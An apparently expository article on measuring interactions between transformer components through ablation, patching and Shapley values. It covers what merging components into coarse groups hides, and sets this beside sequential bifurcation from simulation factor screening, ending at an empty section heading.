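# Grouping model components into larger units to measure how they interact

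## Interactions between model components and the cost of measuring them

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how the processes inside a trained neural network produce its behaviour. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) remark in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that engineers specify how a network learns but not what it learns. Researchers therefore have to discover by experiment what each internal part does. The basic experiment is to disable a part, run the network again and see what changes.

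Disabling a model's components one at a time can give a misleading picture of their effects. Two components may do the same job, so that disabling either one changes almost nothing, or one component may be useless without another. To detect these interactions, researchers have to disable components in combination, and the number of combinations doubles with each component added. They therefore often treat a whole layer, or a set of similar components, as a single unit to switch on or off. This takes far fewer measurements, but the results describe the group, and most people who run these experiments want to know about the individual components.

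### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer reads text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector at each position then passes through a stack of layers, and every layer adds something to it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Each layer has an attention block and a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, and performs two additions, given here in a simplified version of the notation in *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026):

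x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Each part of the model adds to the stream without overwriting it, so its output stays available to all later parts unless one of them cancels it by adding its opposite.

The attention block consists of several parallel attention heads, each of which copies information from some positions in the text to others. The MLP works on one position at a time, and its smallest parts are neurons. In an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), attention heads bring "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" together at one position, and the MLP there combines them into a representation of the Golden Gate Bridge.

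Single neurons are hard to interpret because a model has to represent far more concepts than it has neurons, and it spreads each concept over many of them. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) gives this arrangement, called superposition, as the main obstacle to interpreting MLP layers. Researchers get around it by training a second network to re-express the model's internal activity as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. The entries are called learned features, and many of them match something a person can name. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) distinguishes heads and neurons, which are places in the architecture, from features, which are hypotheses about the variables a model uses. The distinction matters less for an ablation experiment, because an experimenter can switch off either kind. Here, a component is any part that an experimenter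 can intervene on separately, whether it is a head, a neuron or a learned feature.

### Ablation and patching

Ablating a component means replacing its output with something uninformative while the rest of the model runs as usual. The crudest replacement is zero, but zero has no special meaning for a head or a neuron, so many researchers prefer the component's average output over a set of texts, or its output on another text. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends the last option, which is called activation patching.

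In one example, a researcher gives the model "The Louvre is in" and saves the outputs of its components. The researcher then gives it "The Colosseum is in", overwrites one component's output with the saved one, and compares the model's scores for "Rome" and "Paris". If the score for "Rome" falls relative to the score for "Paris", the component carried information about which landmark the text mentions. Overwriting a component that only registers that the text is in English will have no effect, since both texts are in English. The scores are logits, the numbers a model assigns to each possible next token before it converts them to probabilities. A common measure is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one.

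The experiment can also be run in reverse, by inserting outputs from the Colosseum sentence into the run on the Louvre sentence to see which ones restore the answer "Rome". Heimersheim and Nanda call the first direction noising and the second denoising. They stress that the two are not symmetric, since noising tests which outputs are necessary for the correct answer and denoising tests which are sufficient to restore it.

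In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) ranked attention heads by both methods on a task in which the model must work out who receives something ("Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to"). They used GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use for experiments. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.92 when the replacement came from the same sentence with the names swapped, but only 0.51 when it came from a sentence in which no name occurs twice. Which components look important in an ablation can therefore depend on the model, the texts and the choice of replacement.

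### Ablation effects and interactions

Write e(M) for the ablation effect of a set M of components: the amount by which the chosen measure drops when an experimenter ablates all of M together. Ablating nothing changes nothing, so e of the empty set is 0. If components contributed independently, e(M) would equal the sum of the single effects. Usually it doesn't, and the interaction I(T) keeps account of the difference. For a pair:

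I({a, b}) = e({a, b}) − e({a}) − e({b})

With three components, the pair effects come off and the single effects, by then subtracted too often, go back on:

I({a, b, c}) = e({a, b, c}) − e({a, b}) − e({a, c}) − e({b, c}) + e({a}) + e({b}) + e({c})

In general, with |T| for the number of components in T,

I(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |A|) · e(A), summed over all subsets A of T.

The interaction of a single component is its own ablation effect. The sum of I(T) over every non-empty subset T of M equals e(M), so the interactions hold the same information as the ablation effects, sorted by which components have to be involved. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, use this decomposition to look for hidden backups in language models, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove a version of it for activation patching. Mathematicians call I(T) a Möbius coefficient, and game theorists call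 it a Harsanyi dividend. *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (2026) describes it as the part of the total that the members of a set create jointly and that no smaller subset creates.

Two hypothetical pairs of heads illustrate what the sign of an interaction means. Suppose the logit difference in the intact model is 3. In the first pair, head A writes the right answer into the residual stream, and head B does so only when A fails to. Ablating A lowers the logit difference by only 0.5, because B makes up for most of the loss. Ablating B has no effect, but ablating both reduces the logit difference to 0. In the second pair, head C finds the relevant name and head D copies it to the output, so neither contributes without the other. Ablating C, D, or both lowers the logit difference by 2.

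| Pair | First alone | Second alone | Sum | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, backing each other up | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 3 | +2.5 |
| C and D, in series | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | −2 |

Ablating components together is superadditive if the effect is larger than the sum of the effects of ablating each one separately, and subadditive if it is smaller. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the pure cases as logic gates. In an OR gate, either input is enough, so ablating just one does nothing and the interaction is positive. In an AND gate, both inputs are necessary, so ablating either one does all the damage and the interaction is negative. The third type, the ADDER gate, sums its inputs and has no interaction.

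Interactions in GPT-2 small can be positive or negative. Gong and colleagues ablated three heads together with eight known backups and found that the damage was 1.9 times the sum of the damage from the individual ablations. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested 36 pairs in which one group of heads supplies information that the other group needs, and all 36 interactions were negative, ranging from −0.004 to −0.503.

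Components interact, even though each only adds its output to a shared stream, because later parts of the model process that stream nonlinearly. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that the interaction between a component and the signals that bypass it is zero when everything downstream is affine, meaning linear apart from a constant. They also checked 129 small transformers that a compiler called Tracr had built from short programs. In 99 of these, no such interaction exceeded 0.00001. Researchers use compiled models like these to benchmark methods for finding important components, so a method can do well on the benchmark without being tested on interactions.

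### Two meanings of "redundancy"

Papers use "redundancy" for both subadditive and superadditive interactions. In *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Rai and Ganguly (2026) studied a transformer that sorts jets, the sprays of particles from a collider, by whether a top quark produced them. They ablated its six most important heads in pairs. For L0H1 and L1H3, which are in different layers, the separate effects added up to 3.01, but the joint effect was 2.57. Rai and Ganguly interpret such a shortfall as redundancy, arguing that when one head is removed, the other partly compensates. But compensation would make the single ablations look mild and the joint one severe, which is the superadditive pattern that Gong and colleagues found for backup heads.

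The confusion probably arises because the sign of an interaction depends on whether the experiment adds parts or removes them. Interaction scores for pairs are common in work on explaining predictions, and Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, report that a positive score is usually read as synergy and a negative one as redundancy. That reading makes sense when the experiment starts with everything masked and adds parts back. Two copies of the same information are then worth little more than one, so the joint gain is less than the sum of the separate gains. When the experiment starts with the intact model and removes parts, the same two copies give the opposite sign. In a system with only two parts, the scores from the two methods are exact negatives of each other.

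The most negative pairs in the jet study need a separate caution. L0H1 and L0H2 have separate effects of about 1.51 and 0.73, and their joint effect is 0.73, so ablating both heads did less harm than ablating L0H1 alone and exactly as much as ablating L0H2 alone. The other three pairs within a single layer follow the same pattern to within rounding, but the cross-layer pairs do not. Heads in the same layer cannot read each other's output, so a series connection cannot explain the pattern. The second mask may simply have replaced the first in these runs.

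### One score per component

A table of interactions is too long to read for more than a handful of components, and researchers often want a single score for each. The best-known score is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1951 as a way to divide the proceeds of a joint venture. In terms of interactions:

Shapley value of i = Σ I(T) / |T|, summed over all sets T that contain i.

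Each interaction is split equally among the components involved. Head A gets 0.5 + 1.25 = 1.75 and its backup B gets 1.25, although ablating B alone has no effect. C and D get 2 − 1 = 1 each. For each pair, the two values add up to the joint effect.

Most textbooks start from a different definition of the Shapley value. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the average amount a player adds on joining the players before it, taken over every possible order. *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) sets out the equivalence between this definition and splitting each interaction equally among its members. A three-player example from Rozemberczki and colleagues can be used to check it. The players are worth 7, 11 and 14 alone. Players 1 and 2 together are worth 18, players 1 and 3 are worth 21, players 2 and 3 are worth 23, and all three are worth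 25. Only two interactions differ from zero, −2 for players 2 and 3 and −5 for the trio. Player 1 therefore gets 7 − 5/3, or 5⅓, player 2 gets 11 − 1 − 5/3, or 8⅓, and player 3 gets 14 − 1 − 5/3, or 11⅓. Averaging over the six orders gives the same three numbers.

A Shapley value combines a component's individual effect and its interactions into one score, so opposite interactions can cancel. A component with one pair interaction of +2 and another of −2 gets the same Shapley value as an otherwise identical component with neither, so the score cannot show whether a component interacts with others.

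### What the measurements cost

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads in each, 144 heads in all. The table shows how many ablations a complete study would need if it switched off heads, and how many if it switched off layers.

| What is switched off | Number | Pairs | Triples | All subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 144 | 10,296 | 487,344 | 2^144, about 2.2 × 10^43 |
| Layers | 12 | 66 | 220 | 4,096 |

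Each entry requires a run over a whole collection of texts. With the 1,000 prompt pairs that Vaidyanathan and colleagues used, measuring every pair of heads takes about ten million runs. That is feasible for a model of this size, and measuring the triples might be too. Measuring every subset is not feasible, because it would take around 7 × 10^26 years at a billion subsets a second. MLP neurons are harder to measure than heads because GPT-2 small has 36,864 of them, which form about 680 million pairs.

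Interactions among more than two components are not guaranteed to be small, so stopping at pairs can miss large effects. If any one of three heads can do a job alone, ablating one or two of them has no effect, and the entire effect of ablating all three comes from their three-way interaction. Aghilar and colleagues build their argument on a similar case, in which inputs are revealed rather than removed. Their label depends on whether the number of ones among three binary inputs is odd or even, so revealing one or two inputs doesn't help predict it, but revealing all three determines it.

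Exhaustive measurement works for a small selection of components. Aghilar and colleagues measured all 1,024 subsets of ten GPT-2 heads, and an eleventh head would have doubled the work. Sampling can reduce the number of measurements. Rozemberczki and colleagues describe how to estimate Shapley values from a limited number of random orders, but this gives averaged scores and leaves the separate interactions unknown. Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that the only methods guaranteed to account for all interactions require a full combinatorial search, which is intractable for the models people now care about.

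### Groupings and the coarse game

The remaining way to economise is to have fewer things to switch. A unit is whatever an experiment treats as indivisible, either one component or a group that the experimenter always ablates together. A grouping divides all the components into units that do not overlap. For a set J of units, the ablation effect is

e_coarse(J) = e(all components that belong to units in J).

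These effects make up the coarse game, which game theorists call the quotient game. A coarse game with k units has 2^k entries, from which researchers can compute interactions and Shapley values as they would for single components. The Owen value, a relative of the Shapley value, divides each interaction among groups first and then among their members. Grouping leaves out entries of the full table but adds no error of its own, because every number in the coarse game also appears in the full table. If each unit is the set of heads in one layer, the coarse game of GPT-2 small keeps 4,096 of the 2^144 entries.

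Vaidyanathan and colleagues study a coarse game with just two units. The first is a set of 26 heads in GPT-2 small that earlier researchers had identified as the circuit for working out who receives something. A circuit is a subset of a model's parts said to carry out a particular behaviour. The other 118 heads form the second unit. Ablating the circuit lowers the logit difference by 4.75, ablating the rest lowers it by 1.44, and ablating all 144 heads lowers it by only 3.68. The interaction between the units is −2.52, allowing for rounding. The 118 heads therefore help while the circuit is in place. Once the circuit is ablated, they push the model towards the wrong name, and ablating them as well raises the logit difference by 1.08.

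Three ablations were enough to establish this fact about the model. But the −2.52 does not show which of the 118 heads change sides, or whether a few do so strongly or many do so weakly. Some heads may also interact positively with heads in the other group, with negative interactions outweighing them.

Heimersheim and Nanda advise researchers to begin with coarse units and move to finer ones, and much practical work follows this order. The approach relies on the coarse results showing where to look next, and in particular on a group with no effect containing no component that matters. Whether that holds depends on what can be inferred about a group's members from a measurement on the whole group.

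## What merging does to interactions: a four-component example

A group with no effect can contain components that matter, and a made-up model with only four components is enough to show how. Call them a, b, c and d. Ablating any one of them alone lowers the chosen measure by 1, and only four interactions differ from zero (ac is short for the set {a, c}, and so on):

I(ac) = +2, I(bc) = −2, I(ab) = −1, I(abd) = +6

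Adding up the solo effects and interactions inside a set gives its ablation effect:

| Components ablated | Effects |
|---|---|
| One | a 1, b 1, c 1, d 1 |
| Two | ab 1, ac 4, ad 2, bc 0, bd 2, cd 2 |
| Three | abc 2, abd 8, acd 5, bcd 1 |
| Four | abcd 9 |

Ablating b and c together has no effect. A researcher who merged them into one unit and dropped every unit without an effect would discard two components that each do damage when ablated alone. One of them, b, also takes part in the largest interaction in the model.

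### The merging identity

Say that a set of components touches a unit if it contains at least one of the unit's members. For any set J of units,

I_coarse(J) = Σ I(T), summed over every set T of components that touches each unit in J and no other unit.

The interaction between groups in the coarse game is thus the signed sum of all fine interactions, of any order, that include at least one component from each of those groups and none from outside them. If J is a single group, the sum runs over every set of components inside it, so the group's own effect includes its members' solo effects and all their interactions with one another.

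The proof is a matter of sorting. The coarse effect e_coarse(J) equals the sum of I(T) over all non-empty sets T of components from J's units. Each T touches a definite collection K of units, and K lies inside J. Put all the sets that touch the same K on one pile, and write S(K) for the sum of their interactions. Then

e_coarse(J) = Σ S(K), summed over the non-empty collections K inside J.

The coarse interactions satisfy the same equation, because in any game the interactions add up to the effects. Only one list of numbers can satisfy it for every J. For a single unit, the equation has only one term, so it fixes that term's value. For two units, the pair term must equal the pair's effect minus the two single-unit terms, and the terms for larger sets are fixed in the same way. So S(K) equals I_coarse(K).

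*Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games* (Kępczyński and Skibski, 2025) proves the identity for one merged group, and repeating the merge extends it to any grouping. *Learning to Understand* (Kang, Erginbas and colleagues, 2024) derives the same sum for experiments that mask a model's inputs in batches. The paper calls this aliasing, a signal-processing term for different frequencies becoming indistinguishable when sampling is too sparse.

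Gong and colleagues prove the result for one group and one outside component. They ablate three heads that normally write the right name in GPT-2 small, and measure how much this changes the ablation effect of a fourth head, a possible backup. That change is the coarse interaction between the trio and the fourth head. It is the sum of the seven fine interactions that involve the fourth head: three pairs, three triples and one among all four heads.

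The number of terms in a coarse interaction grows quickly with the size of the groups. A unit with g members has 2^g − 1 non-empty subsets, and the number of terms is the product of these counts over the units involved. An interaction between two layers of GPT-2 small, with 12 heads each, has 4,095 × 4,095 terms, or about 16.8 million.

### Two groupings of the same model

Merging two components halves the number of available measurements. *Why Groups Matter* (Chen, Chen and Ye, 2024), a paper on explaining credit scores and other financial models, gives an example in which merging two of three features leaves four of eight measurements. In the four-component model, eight of sixteen remain, counting the one in which nothing is ablated, and which eight remain depends on which components are merged.

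| Merged unit | Coarse term | Fine interactions in the sum | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b} | own effect | a, b, ab: 1 + 1 − 1 | 1 |
| {a, b} | with c | ac, bc, abc: 2 − 2 + 0 | 0 |
| {a, b} | with d | ad, bd, abd: 0 + 0 + 6 | 6 |
| {a, b} | with c and d | acd, bcd, abcd: all 0 | 0 |
| {a, c} | own effect | a, c, ac: 1 + 1 + 2 | 4 |
| {a, c} | with b | ab, bc, abc: −1 − 2 + 0 | −3 |
| {a, c} | with d | ad, cd, acd: all 0 | 0 |
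| {a, c} | with b and d | abd, bcd, abcd: 6 + 0 + 0 | 6 |

In both cases, the two components left outside the merged unit keep their solo effects of 1 and do not interact with each other, and the terms add up to 9, the effect of ablating everything. The ablation effects give the same values directly. For example, the interaction between {a, b} and d is their joint effect of 8 minus their separate effects of 1 and 1, which is 6.

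The two groupings nevertheless suggest different models. After merging a and b, component c looks independent of everything else, and the only interaction is a strong superadditive one between the other two units. After merging a and c, every unit interacts with another, and the largest interaction involves all three units.

Jansma (2024), in *A Mereological Approach to Higher-Order Structure in Complex Systems*, argues that different ways of dividing a system into parts give different but equally valid accounts of its interactions. (Mereology is the study of parts and wholes.) This is right in the sense that each coarse game gives the correct effect for every ablation that respects its grouping. But it is less helpful for understanding what c does, since c appears independent only because a and b were merged.

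Merging is also gentler than some other operations called coarse-graining, because it only discards measurements. In Jansma's worked example from physics, coarse-graining removes every second spin from a chain of tiny magnets and sums over the states it could have been in, which produces new measurements for the spins that remain.

### Cancellation, absorption and change of order

The interaction between {a, b} and c is zero because of cancellation between groups. In the intact model, ablating c worsens the measure by 1. If a is already gone, ablating c worsens it by 3, because a and c back each other up. If b is already gone, ablating c improves it by 1. With both a and b gone, ablating c worsens it by 1, as in the intact model. The coarse game includes only the intact case and the case with both gone, so it can't distinguish c from a component that works alone. Exact cancellation is unlikely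 in a real network, but partial cancellation can push an important interaction far down a ranking.

Merging a and c also hides their interaction of +2, a sign of redundancy, by absorbing it into the group's own effect. A coarse effect of 4 could equally come from two independent components with effects of 2 each, or from one component with an effect of 4 and another with none. Negative interactions disappear in the same way. The merged unit {a, b} has an effect of 1, the same as if b did nothing. In {b, c}, the internal interaction of −2 exactly offsets the two solo effects, so the merged unit has no effect.

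Kępczyński and Skibski give an example in which the choice of group decides whether merging absorbs an interaction. Players 1 and 2 produce one unit of a good together, players 3 and 4 produce another, and nobody produces anything without their partner. Merging 1 and 2 turns their interaction into the merged player's own output. Merging 1 and 3 keeps both interactions, which are now between the merged player and each of the remaining players. The merged player's Shapley value is 1 in both cases, even though removing players 1 and 2 destroys one unit of the good and removing 1 and 3 destroys both. Scores that divide credit among a group's members raise further problems. *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition* (Zheng, Deng and Zhang, 2025) shows that interactions that include only part of a group can make the group's score differ from the sum of its members' scores.

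A merge can also lower the apparent order of an interaction, which is the number of units that seem to be involved in it. The +6 interaction among a, b and d appears as a pairwise interaction after merging a and b, but still as a three-way interaction after merging a and c. A merge can never raise the order, because a set of components cannot be spread across more units than it has members.

Lowering the order of an interaction by merging components is sometimes useful. Researchers who can run only single and pairwise ablations would predict a total effect of 3 for the original four components, but the true value is 9. After merging a and b, the same method gives 9, because the three-way interaction among a, b and d has become a pairwise one. After merging a and c, it gives 3 again. A pairwise interaction between {a, b} and d is not evidence that either a or b interacts with d on its own.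 Someone who split {a, b} to find out which member interacts with d would measure 2 for ad and 2 for bd, the sums of the solo effects, and could wrongly conclude that the original result was noise.

### What a coarse interaction implies

If a coarse interaction is non-zero, at least one fine interaction in its sum is also non-zero. That fine interaction involves at least one member of every unit concerned, so a three-way coarse interaction cannot arise from pairs alone. If the sum has n terms and equals x, at least one term must be as large as x/n, ignoring signs. For example, the interaction of 6 between {a, b} and d has three terms, so at least one must have a size of 2 or more. For two whole layers of GPT-2 small, the sum has 16.8 million terms, so the bound is too small to be useful in practice.

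A coarse interaction of zero does not imply independence, because nonzero terms in the sum can cancel. Kang and colleagues distinguish sums with no nonzero terms, exactly one, and several. A total of zero rules out only the case of exactly one. To tell the other two apart, they repeat the measurements with some inputs masked throughout, which removes every interaction involving those inputs from the sum. In an ablation study, the equivalent is to leave a member of the group intact. In the four-component model, leaving b intact reduces the sum for {a, b} and c to I(ac), which reveals the hidden +2.

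Leaving out one member at a time does not reveal every cancellation. Take a group {p, q, r} and an outside component x, with I(px) = +1, I(qx) = −1, I(prx) = −1, I(qrx) = +1 and no other interactions between them. The total is 0, and it stays 0 when p, q or r is left out. Only leaving out two members at once can give a non-zero result. Kang and colleagues avoid most such cases by assuming that the non-zero interactions are few and scattered at random.

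Kang and colleagues have some evidence that interactions are few. In three models with about 20 inputs each, for breast cancer diagnosis, sentiment analysis and multiple-choice questions, a few thousand interactions out of roughly a million were enough to reproduce the output almost perfectly. If most terms are close to zero, fewer sums contain two large terms that could cancel. But these were interactions between inputs, and interactions between heads or neurons inside a model may behave differently. The assumption that interactions are scattered at random is also doubtful for a network with several copies of the same mechanism, and Kang and colleagues expect related interactions to occur together in language.

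Measuring more of the output also gives some protection against cancellation. Gong and colleagues record the change in the logit of every token in the vocabulary, so interactions would have to cancel for all tokens at once to disappear from the measurement. In a study that records a single logit difference, they would only have to cancel in that difference.

### Interactions that share a sign

Fine interactions cannot cancel if they all have the same sign, because their sum is then zero only if every one of them is zero. In this case, a coarse interaction of zero does mean that no fine interaction links exactly those groups. Kępczyński and Skibski call a game positive if all its interactions, including the solo effects, are zero or more. If b and c interacted by +2 instead of −2, for example, the coarse interaction between {a, b} and c would be 4, and c would not appear independent.

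The other two losses occur even when no interaction is negative. In *Reasoning with Mass Distributions*, Kruse, Nauck and Klawonn (2013) use a theory of evidence in which an expert spreads one unit of belief over sets of possible answers. Merging answers adds up the amounts by the same identity, and no amount can be negative, but they note that moving to the coarser list still generally loses information. Similarly, in an ablation study with only non-negative interactions, an interaction of 6 between the merged unit {a, b} and d could come from ad, bd, abd, or some mixture of them.

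*An Anchor-and-Propagate Scheme for Certified $O(n^2)$ Computation of Shapley Vectors* (2025) notes that non-negative interactions make a game convex. For ablations, convexity means that removing a component never does less damage when more of the others are already gone. Convexity is a weaker condition than a shared sign, but it still rules out complete cancellation between two groups, because their coarse interaction is a sum of terms, one for each pair of members from different groups. Each term is the extra damage from losing one member when the other is already gone, which convexity prevents from being negative.

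The same paper also analyses product games, in which each player multiplies the total by a fixed factor. Interactions in these games can easily differ in sign. Suppose a model scores 1 and ablating any of three components halves its score, whatever else is missing. The solo effects are 0.5, each pair interaction is −0.25 and the three-way interaction is +0.125, so the signs alternate with the order. If two of the components are merged, their interaction with the third is −0.25 − 0.25 + 0.125 = −0.375. The terms partly cancel, but the total is nonzero, so the interaction between the units is still detectable.

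GPT-2 small has interactions of both signs, so it is not safe to assume that all interactions in a model share a sign. Coarse measurements cannot establish a shared sign for part of a model either. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found 36 negative interactions between groups of heads, but these are sums, and some of their terms may be positive. Anyone who relies on a shared sign needs a reason from outside the coarse game.

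## Testing factors in groups: sequential bifurcation

Long before researchers ablated attention heads, statisticians using group screening had to decide when to rely on inputs' effects sharing a sign. Group screening is a method for finding the few inputs that matter among many. An experimenter changes a whole group of inputs at once, drops the group if the output stays the same, and otherwise tests its members in smaller groups or one by one. In *A Two-Phase Screening Procedure for Simulation Experiments*, Sanchez, Wan and Lucas (2005) trace the idea to blood tests that screened new soldiers for syphilis during the Second World War. Suppose 1 recruit in 100 is infected and a laboratory pools the blood of ten recruits at a time. For 1,000 recruits, it runs 100 pooled tests and then retests everyone in the nine or ten pools that come back positive, for a total of about 196 tests instead of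 1,000.

Unlike infected samples, two inputs can have effects that cancel each other. When the statistician G. S. Watson applied the method to experiments in 1961, he made strict assumptions. Every factor (the statisticians' word for an input) has the same chance of mattering, independently of the others. All factors that matter have the same effect, in a direction the experimenter knows beforehand, and factors do not interact. The groups are of equal size, the noise follows a normal distribution with a known and constant variance, and a suitable experimental design exists. Watson offered these assumptions only as a simple starting point. Later methods relaxed many of them but usually still assumed that the directions were known.

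### The steps of sequential bifurcation

Classical group screening tests the groups in one round and the individual members of the groups that pass in a second. Sequential bifurcation, which Bettonvil developed in a 1990 doctoral thesis, instead keeps splitting the groups that pass into smaller ones. It is meant for simulation models, programs that imitate a system such as a factory or an ecosystem and can have hundreds of inputs.

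Each factor gets two settings, low and high, chosen so that the high setting never lowers the output. Write y(j) for the output when factors 1 to j are high and the rest are low. For K factors, the procedure that Kleijnen, Bettonvil and Persson (2003) describe in *Finding the Important Factors in Large Discrete-Event Simulation* runs as follows:

1. Put the factors in order, with similar ones side by side and those likely to matter most at the end.
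2. Run the model with every factor low and again with every factor high. If y(K) − y(0) is negligible, stop.
3. Split the group after some factor j and run y(j). The first part has the effect y(j) − y(0) and the second part has the effect y(K) − y(j).
4. Drop any part with a negligible effect. Split the others in the same way until only single factors are left.

Each split needs only one new run, because y(j) is used to calculate the effects of both parts. If one factor out of 1,024 matters and every split halves the group, the search takes 12 runs. If all 1,024 matter, it takes 1,025, as many as testing them one at a time, so the method is worthwhile only when important factors are rare. The effect of a group is an upper limit on the effect of any member, so an interrupted search still gives useful limits for factors it hasn't tested individually.

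In an ablation experiment, "high" would mean ablated, and y(j) would be the ablation effect of the first j components. The experimenter would measure each later group with all the earlier components ablated. The earlier ablations make no difference to a group's measured effect unless components interact, in which case they matter a great deal.

### A supply chain with 92 factors

Kleijnen and colleagues applied the method to a simulated supply chain at Ericsson, the Swedish telecommunications company. Their largest model had 92 factors, including product demand, transport speeds and the share of products that pass each test, and its output was the weekly cost. A single run took 40 minutes, even after the team had sped up the code. Ericsson could not supply realistic ranges for the factors, so the team changed most of them by 5 percent and transport speeds by 25 percent. Different ranges could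 have produced a different shortlist.

The chain cost 3.98 million a week on average with every factor low and 34.01 million with every factor high. The first split separated 79 factors that the company controls from 13 that it does not. With only the 79 high, the cost was 9.25 million, so they accounted for 5.3 million of the increase and the other 13 for 24.8 million. At a later step, factors 50 to 79 had a combined effect much smaller than its standard error, so the team dropped all 30 together.

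The search tested 21 combinations of settings and produced a shortlist of 11 factors. Demand for one fast-selling product accounted for 16.2 million, more than half of the total increase. The team ran each combination five times to average out noise, for a total of 105 runs, or 70 hours. Testing the factors one at a time with the same repetition would have taken 310 hours.

In a check on a newer version of the supply chain, the team held the important factors fixed and switched all the others from low to high together. The cost did not change significantly. But this check is also a group test, so two discarded factors with opposite effects could cancel out, just as they could in the search.

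### Three assumptions and a wrong sign

*Testing the Assumptions of Sequential Bifurcation for Factor Screening* (2017) lists the conditions under which the method is valid. First, a second-order polynomial has to approximate the model well. Such a polynomial has a linear term and a squared term for each factor, and a term for each pair of factors. In an ablation study, where every component is either intact or ablated, this condition amounts to assuming that no interaction involves more than two components.

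Second, the experimenter must know the sign of every main effect. A factor's main effect is the change in the output when the factor goes from low to high, averaged over all settings of the other factors. Third, a factor without an important main effect must not take part in important interactions. Statisticians call this condition heredity.

The search can miss important factors if the experimenter is wrong about the sign of a single effect, even when there are no interactions. In an example with eight factors, raising factors 2, 3 and 8 from low to high increases the output by 5, 4 and 12, raising factor 4 decreases it by 9, and the other four have no effect. The table compares an experimenter who wrongly expects factor 4 to increase the output with one who expects the decrease and swaps the factor's two settings.

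| Factors tested | Effect with factor 4 the wrong way round | Effect with factor 4 the right way round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | 12 | 30 |
| 1 to 4 | 0, so dropped | 18 |
| 5 to 8 | 12 | 12 |
| Final shortlist | 8 | 2, 3, 4 and 8 |

The mistake makes the search miss three of the four important factors, including two whose signs were right. The experimenter gets no warning, because a successful search also finds groups with no effect, such as factors 5 and 6 here. A clearly negative group effect would reveal a wrong sign, but the stopping rule used at Ericsson treated negative groups like negligible ones and did not split them further.

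Sanchez and colleagues measured how wrong signs affect the search on artificial models with 7 to 511 factors. They used controlled sequential bifurcation (CSB), a version that repeats runs until it can limit the rate of errors. When every sign was right, CSB found at least 99.9 percent of the factors with the largest effects. When about a quarter of the effects were negative, it found around 88 percent in most of the models. When half were negative, it found no important factors in 5,800 trials. These failed searches averaged about 11 runs regardless of the number of factors, while a correct search through 511 factors took about 19,000. A researcher could easily mistake such a short, failed search for a clear negative result.

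Researchers disagree about how realistic it is to know the signs of the effects. Kleijnen and colleagues find it easy in practice because, for example, faster transport means less stock in progress and therefore lower costs. Sanchez and colleagues doubt that even experts can do it for complex models with several hundred factors. Neural networks look closer to the second case. The 118 heads outside the name-finding circuit in GPT-2 small help as a group while the circuit is intact but do harm once it is ablated.

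### Grouping by sign

The obvious remedy is to group only factors with the same sign. Kleijnen and colleagues recommend testing any factor whose sign is uncertain on its own. Sanchez and colleagues first estimate all the signs in a preliminary experiment that varies every factor at once in a balanced set of combinations. They then search the positive and negative factors separately. This two-phase version found at least 99.7 percent of the largest effects, whatever the mix of signs. With 511 factors and no negative effects, it took 19,528 runs on average, about 2 percent more than ordinary CSB.

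However, the preliminary experiment needs at least one more run than there are factors. That adds little when noise already requires thousands of runs. But a neural network normally gives the same output every time on the same texts, so without interactions, those first runs would already give every main effect exactly, and a group search would be unnecessary.

Sorting by sign gets harder when an experiment records several outputs. In *Factor Screening for Simulation with Multiple Responses*, Shi, Kleijnen and Liu (2012) studied a Chinese car-parts supply chain in which extra trucks shorten delivery cycles but raise the number of parts delivered. They sort factors into batches so that, for each output, all factors in a batch change it in the same direction. Two outputs require up to two batches, and n outputs require up to 2^(n−1).

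*Design of Experiments for Screening* (Woods and Lewis, 2015) describes another approach, which randomly assigns factors to new groups in each round, sometimes swaps their high and low settings, and keeps the factors that appear in important groups across several rounds. Two factors whose effects cancel in one round will probably not cancel in the next. The method takes more runs than other forms of group screening, but simulations suggest that it can handle thousands of factors if very few of them matter.

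### Mirror-image runs

Interactions can mislead the search even when the signs are correct. Heads C and D from the earlier example work in series, so ablating C, D or both lowers the logit difference by 2. Sequential bifurcation measures y(0) = 0, y(1) = 2 and y(2) = 2. It therefore gives C an effect of 2 and D an effect of 0, and the experimenter drops D. If the heads were in the opposite order, the experimenter would drop C instead.

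A foldover design adds a mirror image of each run, in which every high factor becomes low and every low factor becomes high. Write y(−j) for the mirror image of y(j). The effect of the group from factor i to factor j is then

½ · {[y(j) − y(i−1)] + [y(−(i−1)) − y(−j)]}.

The first bracket is the group's effect with all earlier components ablated and all later ones intact, and the second is its effect with the earlier ones intact and the later ones ablated. The two values are 2 and 0 for C, and 0 and 2 for D, so each head gets an effect of 1. This is also each head's Shapley value, and the two measures always agree when no interaction involves more than two components.

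Adding the mirror runs roughly doubles the number of combinations to test. Kleijnen and colleagues analysed the Ericsson model with and without them and found the same 11 factors. The sizes of the effects differed, so they concluded that interactions were important in the model even though they had not changed the shortlist. CSB-X extends CSB in a similar way. According to *Improving the Efficiency and Efficacy of Controlled Sequential Bifurcation*, it controls errors about main effects as well as CSB does, even when pairs of factors interact. Neither the mirror runs nor CSB-X removes the bias from three-way interactions.

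### When heredity fails

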